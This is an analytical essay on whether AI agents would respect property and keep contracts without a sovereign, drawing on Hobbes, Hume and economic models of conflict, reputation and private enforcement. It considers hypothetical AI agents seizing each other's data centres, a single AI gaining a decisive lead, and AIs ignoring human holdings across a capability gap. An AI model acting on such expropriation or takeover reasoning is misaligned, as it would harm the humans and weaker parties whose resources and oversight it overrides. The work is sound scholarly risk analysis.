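# Property and Contract Among AI Agents Without a Sovereign

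## The question and the terms it needs

A state normally protects people's property and enforces their agreements. Its courts settle disputes, and its police carry out the courts' decisions. Some economists and AI safety researchers have asked whether AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and act on their own, would respect each other's property and keep their agreements without such an authority. They have also asked whether these agents would do the same for much weaker agents, including humans. Most of the relevant thinking is older than AI and comes from a long debate among philosophers and economists about how people manage without a state.

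Take a simple case. Agent A could seize a data centre that agent B runs. No court exists, and other agents are watching. (Governments do stand over the firms that run AI agents today, so the case supposes a later world in which those governments no longer have the upper hand.)

The fight itself might deter A, which would use up resources, might lose, and might wreck the machines it wanted. A would also lose B as a trading partner, because B would have little to sell without its data centre and, if it survived, would hardly want to deal with A again. Other agents watching may refuse to trade with A, band together against it, or conclude that taking is now normal and start taking from each other. These risks matter less to a much stronger A, which would use few resources in a fight, need less from B, and have less to fear from the other agents unless they combined.

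A might leave the data centre alone because it doesn't want to take it. Economists usually set that possibility aside because, as the game theorist Roger Myerson explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), an analyst who is free to assume any preferences can "solve" a social problem by teaching the powerful to love justice. AI developers try to shape what their systems want, so selfishness is a less natural assumption for AI agents than for people. The assumption is still useful for finding out what would hold if the training failed.

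### Holdings, property and contract

A *holding* is whatever an agent controls and can use, whether or not anyone recognises a right to it. The data centre is B's holding, and it becomes A's if A takes it. *Expropriation* is taking a holding without the holder's consent. A *property regime* is a shared pattern of behaviour in which agents leave each other's holdings alone and expect the same in return. A *contract regime* is a shared pattern in which agents keep their agreements, even when they have already been paid and have yet to perform. A *sovereign* is an authority that can compel every other agent and is not compelled by any.

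People often treat respect for holdings and performance of contracts as one thing, "the rule of law", but either can fail while the other survives. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), treated them as separate inventions. Property came first in his account. I notice that it pays me to leave you your goods provided you leave me mine, you notice the same, and the habit grows slowly as both of us learn what breaking it costs. Nobody has to promise anything. (Hume added that the habit has a point only where goods are scarce and generosity is limited. Nobody bothers to own the air.)

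Even when possession is stable, people can miss out on large gains from cooperation. Hume's example is two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help with the harvest, but neither has any fondness for the other, so neither expects the favour to be returned. Neither helps, and both lose their crops, even though nobody stole anything. The farmers need a way to trust each other when one has to help before the other, and Hume thought people invented promises for this purpose. Someone who says "I promise" accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks his word.

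Suppose agent B offers to train a model for agent A this week in return for computing time next week. The two may respect each other's data centres and still never make the deal. Conversely, A might pay every bill it owes B, because it values B's business, but take the data centre of agent C, with which it has no dealings.

### How a rule can hold with nobody to enforce it

A rule is *self-enforcing* when no party gains by breaking it while the others follow it. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best available given what the others will do. Hume's example was two men rowing a boat, which course notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) lay out as a game. If both men row, neither does better by stopping, and if both sit, neither does better by rowing alone. If only one rows, he soon gives up. The game therefore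 has two stable outcomes, and once both men are rowing, they need no state to keep them at it.

Rowing is an easy case, though, because neither man is tempted to sit while the other rows, which would get the boat nowhere useful. A is tempted to seize B's data centre, because if B leaves A's alone, A ends up with two. The prospect of future trade can restrain A, depending on its *discount factor*, the number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a gain for each period it has to wait. Say that trade with B brings A 10 units a month, starting next month, and that the data centre is worth 60 to A after its losses in the fight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future trade is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + ... = 90, and A leaves B alone. With a factor of 0.8, the same trade is worth only 40, and A attacks. A's choice changes at a factor of about 0.86.

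In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) gave the general rule that a party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of carrying on. A party's discount factor can be low because it is impatient or because the relationship is likely to end anyway, so an A that expects to outgrow its need for B within a few months will behave much like an impatient one.

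Many games have more than one equilibrium, so the players need some way to settle on the same one. A *focal point* is a solution that agents converge on because each expects the others to pick it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way to arrange it. According to the American Economic Association, many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. The clock and the hour stand out, though neither makes the meeting more valuable.

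Myerson uses the idea to explain ownership. Two players stand near an asset worth 99, and each decides separately whether to claim it or defer. If both claim, they fight, each loses 1, and neither gets the asset.

| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| **Player 1 defers** | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

(Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.)

In one equilibrium player 1 claims and player 2 defers, and in another they do the reverse. Myerson reads the first as player 1 owning the asset and the second as player 2 owning it. In a third equilibrium, which corresponds to unsettled ownership, each player claims with probability 0.99, so they collide about 98% of the time and each gets nothing on average. Two entirely selfish players can therefore avoid the fight if they share an idea of whose asset it is, however arbitrary. The player who defers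 may think the idea unjust, but she would lose 1 by claiming anyway.

The equilibrium in which player 2 is the owner depends on a fight hurting both players. Suppose instead that player 1 always wins a fight and gets the asset minus the losses from fighting, a payoff of 98. Player 1 then does best by claiming the asset, whatever player 2 does, and that equilibrium disappears. Myerson does not discuss this version, which is roughly A's position when A is far stronger than B and nobody else cares.

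### Hobbes and the sword

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the best-known argument that self-interest alone cannot make parties keep their agreements. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651). A covenant in his sense is an agreement in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime.

Hobbes's argument rests partly on greed but mostly on fear. Where nothing prevents an attack, he thinks a cautious man will try to master his neighbours before one of them grows strong enough to master him. Even people who would be content to live within modest bounds have to do this, because others enjoy conquest and will keep expanding. Nobody in that condition has property, only what he can get, "for so long as he can keep it". Agreements are also insecure, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will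 follow, and so betrays himself to an enemy. Any reasonable suspicion therefore makes the agreement void.

Hobbes's argument implies that the watchers in the data centre case could not supply the missing assurance. He held that a small alliance gives no security, because a few more fighters on the other side are enough to win, and that encourages attack. He thought a large crowd is no safer if each member follows his own judgement, because the members disagree about how to use their strength and cancel each other out. His remedy was for everyone to hand their strength to one man or one assembly.

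Hobbes did not apply this view everywhere. Kings have no sovereign above them, and he compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. Yet he conceded that kings' lawlessness does not cause the misery that lawlessness among individuals does, since kings protect their subjects' industry. He also replied to a character he called the fool, who says that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it is to one's advantage. Hobbes answered that breaking a covenant is a mistake when the other side has already performed, because no one survives a state of war without allies, and allies will take in a known deceiver only by error. This argument relies on how observers react to the breach, so it does not require a sovereign.

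The argument needs people to be roughly equal, and Hobbes assumed that they were, since the weakest man can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. The fool's hardest example is a breach so profitable that the person who commits it can afterwards ignore everyone else's power. Hobbes replied that nobody can reasonably count on that outcome. His reply seems fair for a seventeenth-century rebel, but it is less obviously right for an agent with good grounds to think it would win.

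The rival view comes from institutional economics, which studies the rules people live by and what makes them keep those rules. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a survey by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2014), reports that most economists and political scientists side with Hobbes by default, taking a government with coercive power for granted and studying what it should do. But the survey also covers research on places where that government is weak or absent. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources without a state to enforce the rules, Avner Greif studied medieval traders, and Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers in Shasta County, California, settle disputes by social norms.

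Ellickson and others in this tradition still reserved the word "law" for rules that a government enforces. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, drop that restriction. They argue that if a public institution tells agents what counts as wrong, a legal order can rest entirely on *collective punishment*, in which many agents separately refuse to deal with a wrongdoer.

Hobbes held that promises bind people only through fear of the consequences of breaking them, and an economist who studies boycotts could agree. The two camps disagree about whether that fear has to come from a single source.

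### One agent or many

All of this assumes a world of many AI agents with different aims and no authority above them. Some writers think such a world is unlikely. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government or a sufficiently powerful machine could be one. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and to the possibility that whoever gains a decisive lead in a technology such as AI will use it to stop others from catching up.

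A more recent statement of the doubt is *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One AI might dominate the others by moving first. Several AIs might jointly build a successor that represents all their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. The supplement describes the question as a hard call and does not predict outright that a single AI will dominate. It also counts any number of copies working towards the same end as one AI, which seems right here because copies with one goal have no reason to steal from each other.

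If a singleton forms, what happens to everyone's holdings depends mostly on its goals. If none forms, agents that can seriously harm each other have to coexist without a sovereign, which is the problem Hobbes described, except that the parties are not all human.

The two worlds are harder to tell apart than they sound, because Bostrom allowed for a singleton without a ruler. A moral code could require its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents adopt it and can check on each other, the rest may be better off joining. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom would call the result a singleton. A much richer code might meet that standard, but a bare rule against taking other agents' holdings probably doesn't, since it leaves agents free to pursue whatever they like with what they have.

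### Three gaps

A *capability gap* is a difference in agents' ability to fight, produce, plan or coordinate. If the gap between A and B is small, both stand to lose a lot in a fight, and Myerson's ownership game describes them fairly well.

At the same time, the gap between AI agents and humans could be enormous. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that AIs might respect each other's holdings perfectly and ignore ours without being inconsistent. You would not call a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn, and other AIs might not call A a thief for taking a data centre from people. AIs might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, which humans could not take part in. Evidence that AI agents keep their agreements with each other is therefore not yet evidence that they would keep agreements with us. The gap may also change with time.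 The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that humans should care more about sharing laws with robots than about sharing values. He distinguished an early era, when robots are not vastly more capable than people, from a later one when they are.

There can also be a gap between an agent's rights and its abilities. The supplement describes a city whose laws give most of the property, and all the big decisions, to mice. It predicts that the humans in the city would soon hold almost all the power, even though no one could say which day they took over. Humans now own nearly everything on Earth, so growing AI capability would open the same kind of gap even if no law changed. Such gaps can be stable. A frail pensioner generally keeps her house, even though any burglar could take it from her, because the state defends her title.

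## Models of when a stronger agent takes and when it refrains

Suppose no state will punish the burglar for robbing the frail pensioner, the two will never deal with each other again, and no neighbours will shun him afterwards. Whether he takes the house then depends on his strength, the effort and risk of using it, and how badly he wants the house. Economists and biologists have built models from little more than these factors. The models leave out the long relationships and outside punishers that later arguments rely on, so they give an idea of how much restraint can come from strength and the effort and risk of using it alone.

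### A jungle in which taking is free

The simplest of these models is in Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007). Agents are ranked from strongest to weakest, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. Taking by force uses up no resources, since, Rubinstein argues, a weaker agent who knows it will lose can be persuaded to hand over its goods without a fight. Each agent has its own tastes and a limit on how much it can consume. A *jungle equilibrium* is a division of the goods in which no agent both wants and is able to take something from a weaker agent or from the unclaimed goods.

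Such a division is easy to find. The strongest agent picks its favourite bundle from everything there is, the next strongest picks from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Nobody then wants what a weaker agent holds, because it could have picked those goods and didn't. For example, if three agents divide 100 sacks of grain this way and each wants as much as it can get up to 40 sacks, they end up with 40, 40 and 20. The two stronger agents could take the weakest agent's 20 sacks without losing anything, but they leave them alone because they already have all the grain they want.

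The equilibrium is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division would help one agent without hurting another. Giving the third agent something it prefers to its own pick would require a good that was taken before its turn, so a stronger agent has it. That agent would need compensation, which would have to come from an even stronger agent. This continues up to the strongest agent, which already has its favourite of all possible bundles, so any change to its bundle would make it worse off.

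Textbooks also prove that competitive markets are efficient, and Piccione and Rubinstein chose the parallel on purpose. In one of their examples, merchants buy houses from a chief who wants only gold. The merchant with the most gold gets the house he likes best, as the strongest agent would in a jungle. Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise about the message economics students absorb from their courses. Efficiency is a weak standard, since a division in which the strongest agent has everything and enjoys all of it is efficient too.

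The weakest agent's 20 sacks depend on the limit. If the limit were 50, the weakest agent would get nothing, and if there were no limit, the strongest would take all 100. Piccione and Rubinstein accept this. They defend the limit because people can physically consume only so much, and they attribute the desire for ever greater wealth to motives such as status and influence, which standard market models also leave out. That seems reasonable for grain. But an agent that can use every extra data centre has no obvious stopping point, and in that case the weak get nothing in the jungle. Even with the limit, the weakest agent's holding isn't property, because it keeps only what the strong don't happen to want and would lose that if their tastes changed.

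### Jungles with trade and with norms

*Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) models a stronger agent that takes first and trades afterwards. One might expect trade to help the weaker agent, because a trading partner is worth more than a victim. In the paper's example, two agents share four units of each of two goods, and the stronger agent prefers a balanced mix of the two. It can seize any bundle of *x* units of the first good and *y* of the second for which 4*x* + 3*y* is at most 16.

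If trade were impossible, the stronger agent would take 2 units of the first good and 2⅔ of the second, leaving the weaker agent with 2 and 1⅓. If it expects to dictate the terms of a later trade, it takes 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. It likes this bundle less than the other, but the weaker agent now has 3 units of the first good and none of the second, and will accept very poor terms to get some. After the trade, the stronger agent has 3¼ units of each good and the weaker has ¾ of each.

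Houba and Luttens measure the weaker agent's welfare by adding the square roots of its two quantities. Its welfare is about 2.57 if the stronger agent takes what it likes and no trade follows, but 1.73 if they then trade on the stronger agent's terms. The prospect of trade on those terms therefore makes the weaker agent worse off. If the weaker agent dictates the terms instead, its welfare is about 2.60, barely higher than without trade. However, the model assumes that the weaker agent holds no grudge and trades with the stronger agent immediately after being robbed.

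Norms may also restrain a stronger agent. In *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle*, Rubinstein and Yıldız (2021) assume that an agent may use its power only if it can justify its claim. Society accepts certain criteria for ranking agents, such as wealth or education. To justify claiming an object, an agent must rank highest by at least one of these criteria among everyone who wants the object, including its present holder. If several agents qualify, the strongest gets the object.

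How much this restrains the strong depends on the list of criteria. If society accepts a single strict ranking, that ranking determines the outcome and strength is irrelevant. If strength is itself an accepted criterion, the outcome is the same as in the ordinary jungle. The same is true if everyone may argue "I deserve it because I am me", because everyone then has a justification and only their relative power matters.

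Partial restraint can be worse than either extreme, because it can leave no stable assignment. Rubinstein and Yıldız give an example with three agents, three objects and two criteria, in which the strongest agent comes second on both criteria. When both of the others compete with it for an object, it can't justify taking the object, because each of them beats it on one criterion. When only one rival wants the object, the strongest agent can justify taking it and is strong enough to do so. Given the agents' preferences, every possible assignment gives somebody a justified claim that the holder can't resist. In another example, the only stable assignment is inefficient, because two agents would both gain by swapping objects. Rubinstein and Yıldız find that, roughly, stability and efficiency are guaranteed when the power ranking doesn't differ too much from the rankings on the accepted criteria.

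The model also assumes that the strongest agent will choose to justify itself. Nothing in the model would stop an agent from ignoring the criteria, so it describes what a norm does once the strong have accepted it but does not explain why they would accept it.

### Owners who fight back

An agent that uses force usually loses something by it. Biologists study this with the *hawk-dove game*, in which two animals want the same territory, worth *V* to either of them. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, the loser is injured and loses *C*. In the usual version two doves share the territory, but Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that an animal may raise fewer offspring on half a territory than on a whole one in a poorer habitat. In that case sharing makes no sense, and one of the two doves should leave.

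A third strategy, called *bourgeois*, is to play hawk on your own territory and dove on anyone else's. If everybody follows it, owners keep what they have and nobody fights. An intruder who fights an equally strong owner has an even chance of gaining *V*, the value of the territory, or losing *C*, the harm from defeat, for an average of (*V* − *C*)/2. When *C* exceeds *V*, this average is negative and the intruder does better to back down, so the convention is self-enforcing. As in Myerson's claiming game, ownership is only a label that the two sides use to settle who backs down. The opposite convention, under which the newcomer always gets the territory, is stable by the same calculation.

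Now let the intruder win with probability *p*. Its average gain from attacking is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when *p* exceeds *C*/(*V* + *C*). If the harm from losing is twice the territory's value, the intruder attacks once its chance of winning passes two thirds. If the harm is nine times the value, it attacks only above 90%. The risk of heavy losses can therefore deter an intruder that is very likely to win, but not one that is certain to win, because only the loser is harmed.

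The calculation also assumes that the owner is sure to fight. If the owner can instead decide once the attack comes, it does better by fighting only if *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *C*), which is one third when the harm from losing, *C*, is twice the territory's value, *V*. Between one third and two thirds, the owner would rather run than fight, and an intruder who knows this will attack, though it would have stayed away from an owner certain to resist. An owner that can visibly commit itself to fighting back is therefore better protected than one that waits to decide.

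### When a lead in fighting grows

In the hawk-dove game, strength is fixed and requires no prior investment. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) models strength as a choice, with each party dividing its resources between producing things and fighting to gain or defend resources. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used the word anarchy for any such system with no regulation from above, and he insisted that it isn't chaos. The book-chapter version (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives examples including gang warfare in Prohibition Chicago, animal territories, and miners and claim jumpers in the California Gold Rush, which the economist John Umbeck studied in detail.

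The standard formula for who gets what in such a contest gives agent A the share

*F*ₐᵐ / (*F*ₐᵐ + *F*ᵦᵐ),

where *F*ₐ and *F*ᵦ are the fighting efforts of A and B. The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of conflict, or how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in results. If A puts in twice B's effort, it gets about 59% of the resources when *m* is ½, 67% when *m* is 1, and 94% when *m* is 4.

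Hirshleifer found that anarchy can last only if decisiveness (*m*) is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Decisiveness matters because the resources won in one round are used to fight the next. Suppose A and B always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and A starts with twice as much as B. When *m* is 2, A's lead grows from 2:1 to 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1, and B is soon eliminated. When *m* is ½, a lead of 4:1 shrinks to 2:1 and then to about 1.4:1. In this simple version, leads grow if *m* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

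If A is more capable, so that each unit of its effort counts for ten of B's, and everything else is as before, A ends up with ten times B's resources when *m* is ½ and a thousand times when *m* is ¾. Both outcomes meet Hirshleifer's condition on decisiveness. But B may be unable to live on a thousandth of the resources, and anarchy then breaks down because it fails his other condition, that each side has enough to survive.

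He thought anarchy could break down into either hierarchy or *amorphy*, in which nobody holds on to resources long enough to defend them, as when fish feed in the open sea.

Under the ratio formula, an agent that puts no effort into fighting loses everything to an opponent that puts in any. Hirshleifer had pointed out in 1989 that the result of a contest might depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. In that case, an agent that doesn't fight can still keep something, though less as its opponent's effort grows.

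### A third agent, stronger than both

In the models so far, only two agents have mattered at a time. *The Emergence of Enforcement* (Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, 2024) adds a third and finds that the middle agent may leave the weakest alone because a stronger agent is present.

The three agents are called top, middle and weak. The middle and weak agents start with 100 each. In the first period, every agent with any power chooses either to produce, which rules out taking later, or to arm itself. If the middle and weak agents both produce, their holdings grow to 110 each. In the second period, the agents that armed themselves decide how much to take from those below them.

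Taking is costly, and the cost has two parts. One rises faster and faster with the total amount taken. The other depends on the victim, because robbing an agent that has itself been stealing is cheaper. The constants that Anderlini and colleagues give in a footnote make the cost of taking *s* from a victim that has stolen *h*

*s*²/320 + *s*(160 − *h*)/320.

Against a victim that has stolen nothing, the taker takes 80, at a cost of 60, and stops there because the next unit would cost more than it is worth. (Anderlini and colleagues give this cost as 40 in their worked example, which doesn't match their formula. With 60, the gains are smaller but the conclusion still holds.) Against a victim that has stolen 80, the taker takes 120, at a cost of 75.

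Without the top agent, the middle agent would end up with 110 by producing and 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 by taking 80 from the weak agent, so it takes. When the top agent is present, it always arms. If the other two produce, the top agent takes 40 from each. If the middle agent takes 80 from the weak agent first, it becomes the easier target, and the top agent takes 120 from it alone.

| | Top agent's net gain | Middle agent ends with | Weak agent ends with |
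|---|---|---|---|
| No top agent, middle takes | – | 120 | 20 |
| Top agent present, middle produces | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Top agent present, middle takes | 45 | 0 | 20 |

The middle agent prefers 70 to nothing, so it produces and leaves the weak agent alone. The weak agent gives up 40 for this and is still 50 better off than without the top agent.

With more agents, each one gives up less for protection, because the top agent spreads the same 80 over all of them. Anderlini and colleagues prove that with enough agents, there is an outcome in which the top agent takes a little from everyone else and they all produce. This holds however the others are ranked, as long as one agent ranks above them all.

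The assumption about stolen goods is the weak point, since a thief can spend what it steals on its own defence. Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out, arguing that elaborate defences come later in a society's development than loot does. Their assumption fits stored grain, which a stronger robber can steal again, better than it fits a data centre, which may make the agent that seizes it harder to rob. The top agent would then prefer other victims, so the middle agent would have less to fear.

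### Cheaper taking

Anderlini and colleagues note that the cost of taking must be neither too large nor too small. They don't work out how small is too small in their example, but it can be calculated from their formula. If both parts of the cost are halved, as if the top agent had become twice as good at taking, that agent wants to take 240. The other two hold only 220 between them even when both produce, so it takes everything, and the middle agent ends up with nothing whether it steals or produces.

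The top agent reaches this point when its costs fall to about 53% of their original level. If the middle agent's costs instead rise by about 22%, robbing the weak agent no longer yields more than producing, and the weak agent needs no protector. The top agent's presence matters only between these two thresholds, which is not a wide range. The paper's general proofs avoid the problem by assuming that every agent is rich enough never to lose everything. If the middle and weak agents held 1,000 each, a top agent with halved costs would still stop at 240. Their protection depends on their wealth relative to the top agent's cost of taking, and a growing capability gap would lower that cost.

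Even at the original costs, the peaceful outcome may not be the only one. Anderlini and colleagues describe a trading post where many pairs meet under one top agent, each pair with a stronger and a powerless partner. With the same cost formula and 13 pairs, everyone below the top agent can produce, lose about 3 to it, and keep about 107. But there is another equilibrium, in which every stronger partner robs its powerless one. The top agent then takes a total of 120 from the 13 robbers, or about 9 each. Each robber ends up with about 111, which is more than the 110 it could get by not robbing, and each victim ends up with 30.

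Anderlini and colleagues call this a coordination failure, but that name seems wrong because the robbers do better than they would in the peaceful equilibrium. The top agent also does better, with its net gain rising from 20 to 45. Only the powerless agents lose, and they make no decisions in this model.

### Whether the top agent is a sovereign

The model assumes a top agent that meets the definition of a sovereign. This agent issues no rules and judges no disputes, and it doesn't want the middle agent to refrain from taking, since it would gain more by robbing the middle agent after a theft. The weak agent's safety is a by-product of the top agent's greed. Still, the middle agent holds back because a stronger agent stands over it, which is how Hobbes explains order. The model shows how a sovereign's protection could arise without a covenant, but not that agents can do without a sovereign.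 Only the cost of taking protects the other agents from the top agent.

Anderlini and colleagues say they use a single top agent largely for simplicity, and that a group at the top could fill the same role if its members coordinated. But these members would have nobody above them, so they would face the original problem among themselves.

Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, look at whether equals could protect property without a king. Their players can grow corn, buy guns, or pay for security that protects everyone's corn. Guns help a player keep its own corn and steal from others. Because security protects everyone, a player who pays for it also makes its own stealing harder. When everyone chooses at once, nobody pays for security. A king who taxes the players can end the conflict completely, but he is then tempted to keep the surplus.

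In Boyce and Bruner's model, players can sometimes manage without a sovereign if they contribute to common security before deciding how many guns to acquire. Existing security makes guns less useful, so everyone acquires fewer. This requires corn to be productive enough relative to the number of players, and even then their property may not be fully secure. Having more players makes cooperation harder because each is more tempted to let the others contribute, whereas in Anderlini and colleagues' model it helps by spreading the top agent's takings. Boyce and Bruner's players also start with equal endowments, and a player strong enough to ignore the common security would have little reason to contribute to it.

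## Models of repeated dealing, reputation and collective punishment

The models above leave out long relationships and outsiders who punish. Both give an agent more to lose by cheating.

The earlier data centre example set a one-time gain against the discounted value of future trade, and the same comparison can be written as a formula. Say that A can gain *G* by cheating B, either by seizing its data centre or by accepting payment and then not performing, and that honest trade with B is worth *v* to A in every later period. If A's discount factor is *δ* and B never deals with a cheat again, A stays honest as long as

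*G* ≤ *δv*/(1 − *δ*).

With a discount factor of 0.95 and trade worth 1 per period, future trade is worth 19 to agent A. It would therefore not cheat for a gain of 10, but would for a gain of 100.

Suppose ten outsiders also trade with A, each bringing A 1 per period, and all ten would leave if A cheated B. A now stands to lose 11 × 19 = 209, so it turns down the gain of 100. B's own trade accounts for only 19 of that loss. Even if B had nothing to offer, the threat of losing the outsiders' trade, worth 190, would still deter A. A weak agent that can neither fight nor offer much in trade may therefore be safe if the agents A needs would stop trading with A for cheating it.

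The economist J. Patrick Gunning was more pessimistic in 1972. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham 2009) describes his example of a pygmy and a giant who could not make contracts with each other unless a super-giant enforced them. The ten outsiders can enforce such a contract without being stronger than the giant, because they only have to stay away.

The protection weakens as A needs the outsiders less. If A learns to make most of what it used to buy, so that each partner's trade is worth only 0.4, trade with all eleven is worth about 84 and A takes the 100 instead. If each partner's trade is worth 1, at least five of the ten outsiders have to join B in refusing to deal to deter A. Even if all ten join, the boycott has to last 13 periods, and an outsider that values the trade as much as A does loses about 9 units. Before a boycott can start, the outsiders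 have to hear about the breach and agree that it was one, and each needs a reason to give up its trade with A.

### News of the breach

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models each trade as a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, both get nothing. In a single meeting, each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

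Suppose the traders now meet repeatedly but with changing partners, so a cheat may never see his victim again, and everyone knows how everyone else behaved last time. Each trader follows the same rule: he is honest unless his partner broke the rule last time and he did not, in which case he cheats his partner. An offender must stay honest during his punishment and accept the loss, after which his record is clean.

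Suppose a trader earns 1 from an honest trade and 2 from cheating an honest partner, who loses 1. Cheating gains him 1 now, but in his next trade he loses 1 instead of earning 1, which leaves him 2 worse off. He therefore stays honest if his discount factor is at least ½. The proof holds however traders are matched, so honesty doesn't require long relationships with particular partners.

It does require traders to learn how their partners have behaved. Milgrom and colleagues also consider traders who never meet twice, know nothing about a partner's past, and can't affect anyone they will meet later. These traders cheat at every opportunity.

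The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to themselves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe the *contagion strategies* that make this possible. A trader who has been cheated starts cheating everyone he meets, his partners do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the trader who started it.

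The threat is crude because it ruins innocent traders along with the cheat. Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori himself considered such a system "brittle", since even a minor disturbance can end honest trade. The threat is also slow. Even if the number of cheats doubled every period, it would take about ten periods to reach 1,000 traders, and at a discount factor of 0.95 a loss ten periods away counts for only 60% as much as an immediate one. A weak victim that deals with few others would spread the news even more slowly.

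But Kandori also shows that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. This requires someone to keep the labels up to date.

### A private judge

In the model by Milgrom and colleagues, a judge who has no police does that job. They designed the model with medieval merchants' courts in mind, but it is general. Each trade goes through six steps.

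1. Before trading, each trader may pay a fee to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A trader who asked the judge beforehand may now complain to him, at a further cost.
4. If the complainant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge puts any unpaid judgment on permanent record.

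Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat can't trade again unless he pays. They also refuse to deal with anyone who skipped the enquiry into a partner's record. Without this second rule, traders would be tempted to save the enquiry fee, because checking mostly benefits other people by deterring cheats in general.

The damages must be at least as large as the cheat's gain, or cheating would still be profitable. They must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or the victim would not bring the case to the judge. But if they exceed the value of the cheat's future trade, he will refuse to pay.

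In the paper's most demanding example, cheating earns 7 and honest trade earns 1, the judge's fee is a third of the profit from an honest trade, and complaining costs the victim 3. The discount factor is 0.9, so future trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6 after fees. Damages that cost the cheat 6 exactly cancel his gain from cheating. Half of this is lost in the transfer, because he has to sell assets or move them a long way, and the remaining 3 just covers the cost of the victim's complaint. The system works with no margin, so a trader whose future trade was worth slightly less than 6 would ignore the judgment. A much stronger agent that needs little from the others is likely to be in that position.

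If everyone follows the rules, nobody has reason to complain, so the traders pay only the fee. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that merchants had already made trade possible this way, and that states later took over enforcement because they could save this expense. A state that can seize a cheat's goods doesn't have to keep every merchant informed about every other.

The judge could demand a bribe from a trader by threatening to report a judgment that doesn't exist. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand forever. Paying then buys only one more trade, so the trader refuses, and the judge only loses a fee.

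This defence fails in the example above. A trader who pays a small bribe can cheat his next partner for 7, less the fee of a third of a unit, and then leave the market. If he refuses, he keeps honest trade worth only 6, so he would pay a bribe of up to two thirds of a unit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the honest trade is worth almost 13 and he refuses. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide real judgments.

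### What counts as a breach

In the private-judge model, the judge always knows who cheated, and everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast drop the assumption that everyone agrees. In their model, two buyers pay a seller in advance, and a seller that doesn't perform properly avoids the cost of doing the work.

Suppose a seller has two buyers, the price is 10, performance costs 6, and the discount factor is 0.95. The seller saves 6 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer stays away for the next period, the seller loses 3.8 in present value, so cheating is profitable. If both stay away, it loses 7.6, which is more than it saved. The seller therefore deals honestly only if each buyer will also act on the other's complaints.

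Each buyer judges deliveries by its own standards, which others can't easily work out. Most buyers may be content with delivery within ten days, while a manufacturer that keeps no stock needs the goods on the day. When the manufacturer complains, another buyer can't tell whether the seller did anything wrong. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not wrongful but punishes nobody. It could be a council of village elders or a merchants' guild.

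After a bad delivery, one buyer boycotts the seller for two periods and announces whose standards it is applying. The other buyer joins the boycott in the second period if those standards protect its own interests well enough. From then on, the seller expects both buyers to boycott it if it delivers badly again, so it performs.

Hadfield and Weingast argue that a buyer will give up a good trade with a seller who wronged another buyer in order to keep its own protection against being cheated later. A buyer who didn't join the boycott would reveal that the standards no longer suited it. The other buyer would then conclude that the arrangement was over and stop boycotting too, leaving the seller free to cheat them both.

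Hadfield and Weingast use the model to explain features that philosophers have long associated with law. Rules are general because the buyer proposing them has to attract another buyer with different interests. Rules also need to give one clear answer in each case, because buyers who judge a delivery differently could mistake an honest disagreement for a loss of support. This need for one answer may be why established legal systems usually have a single supreme court.

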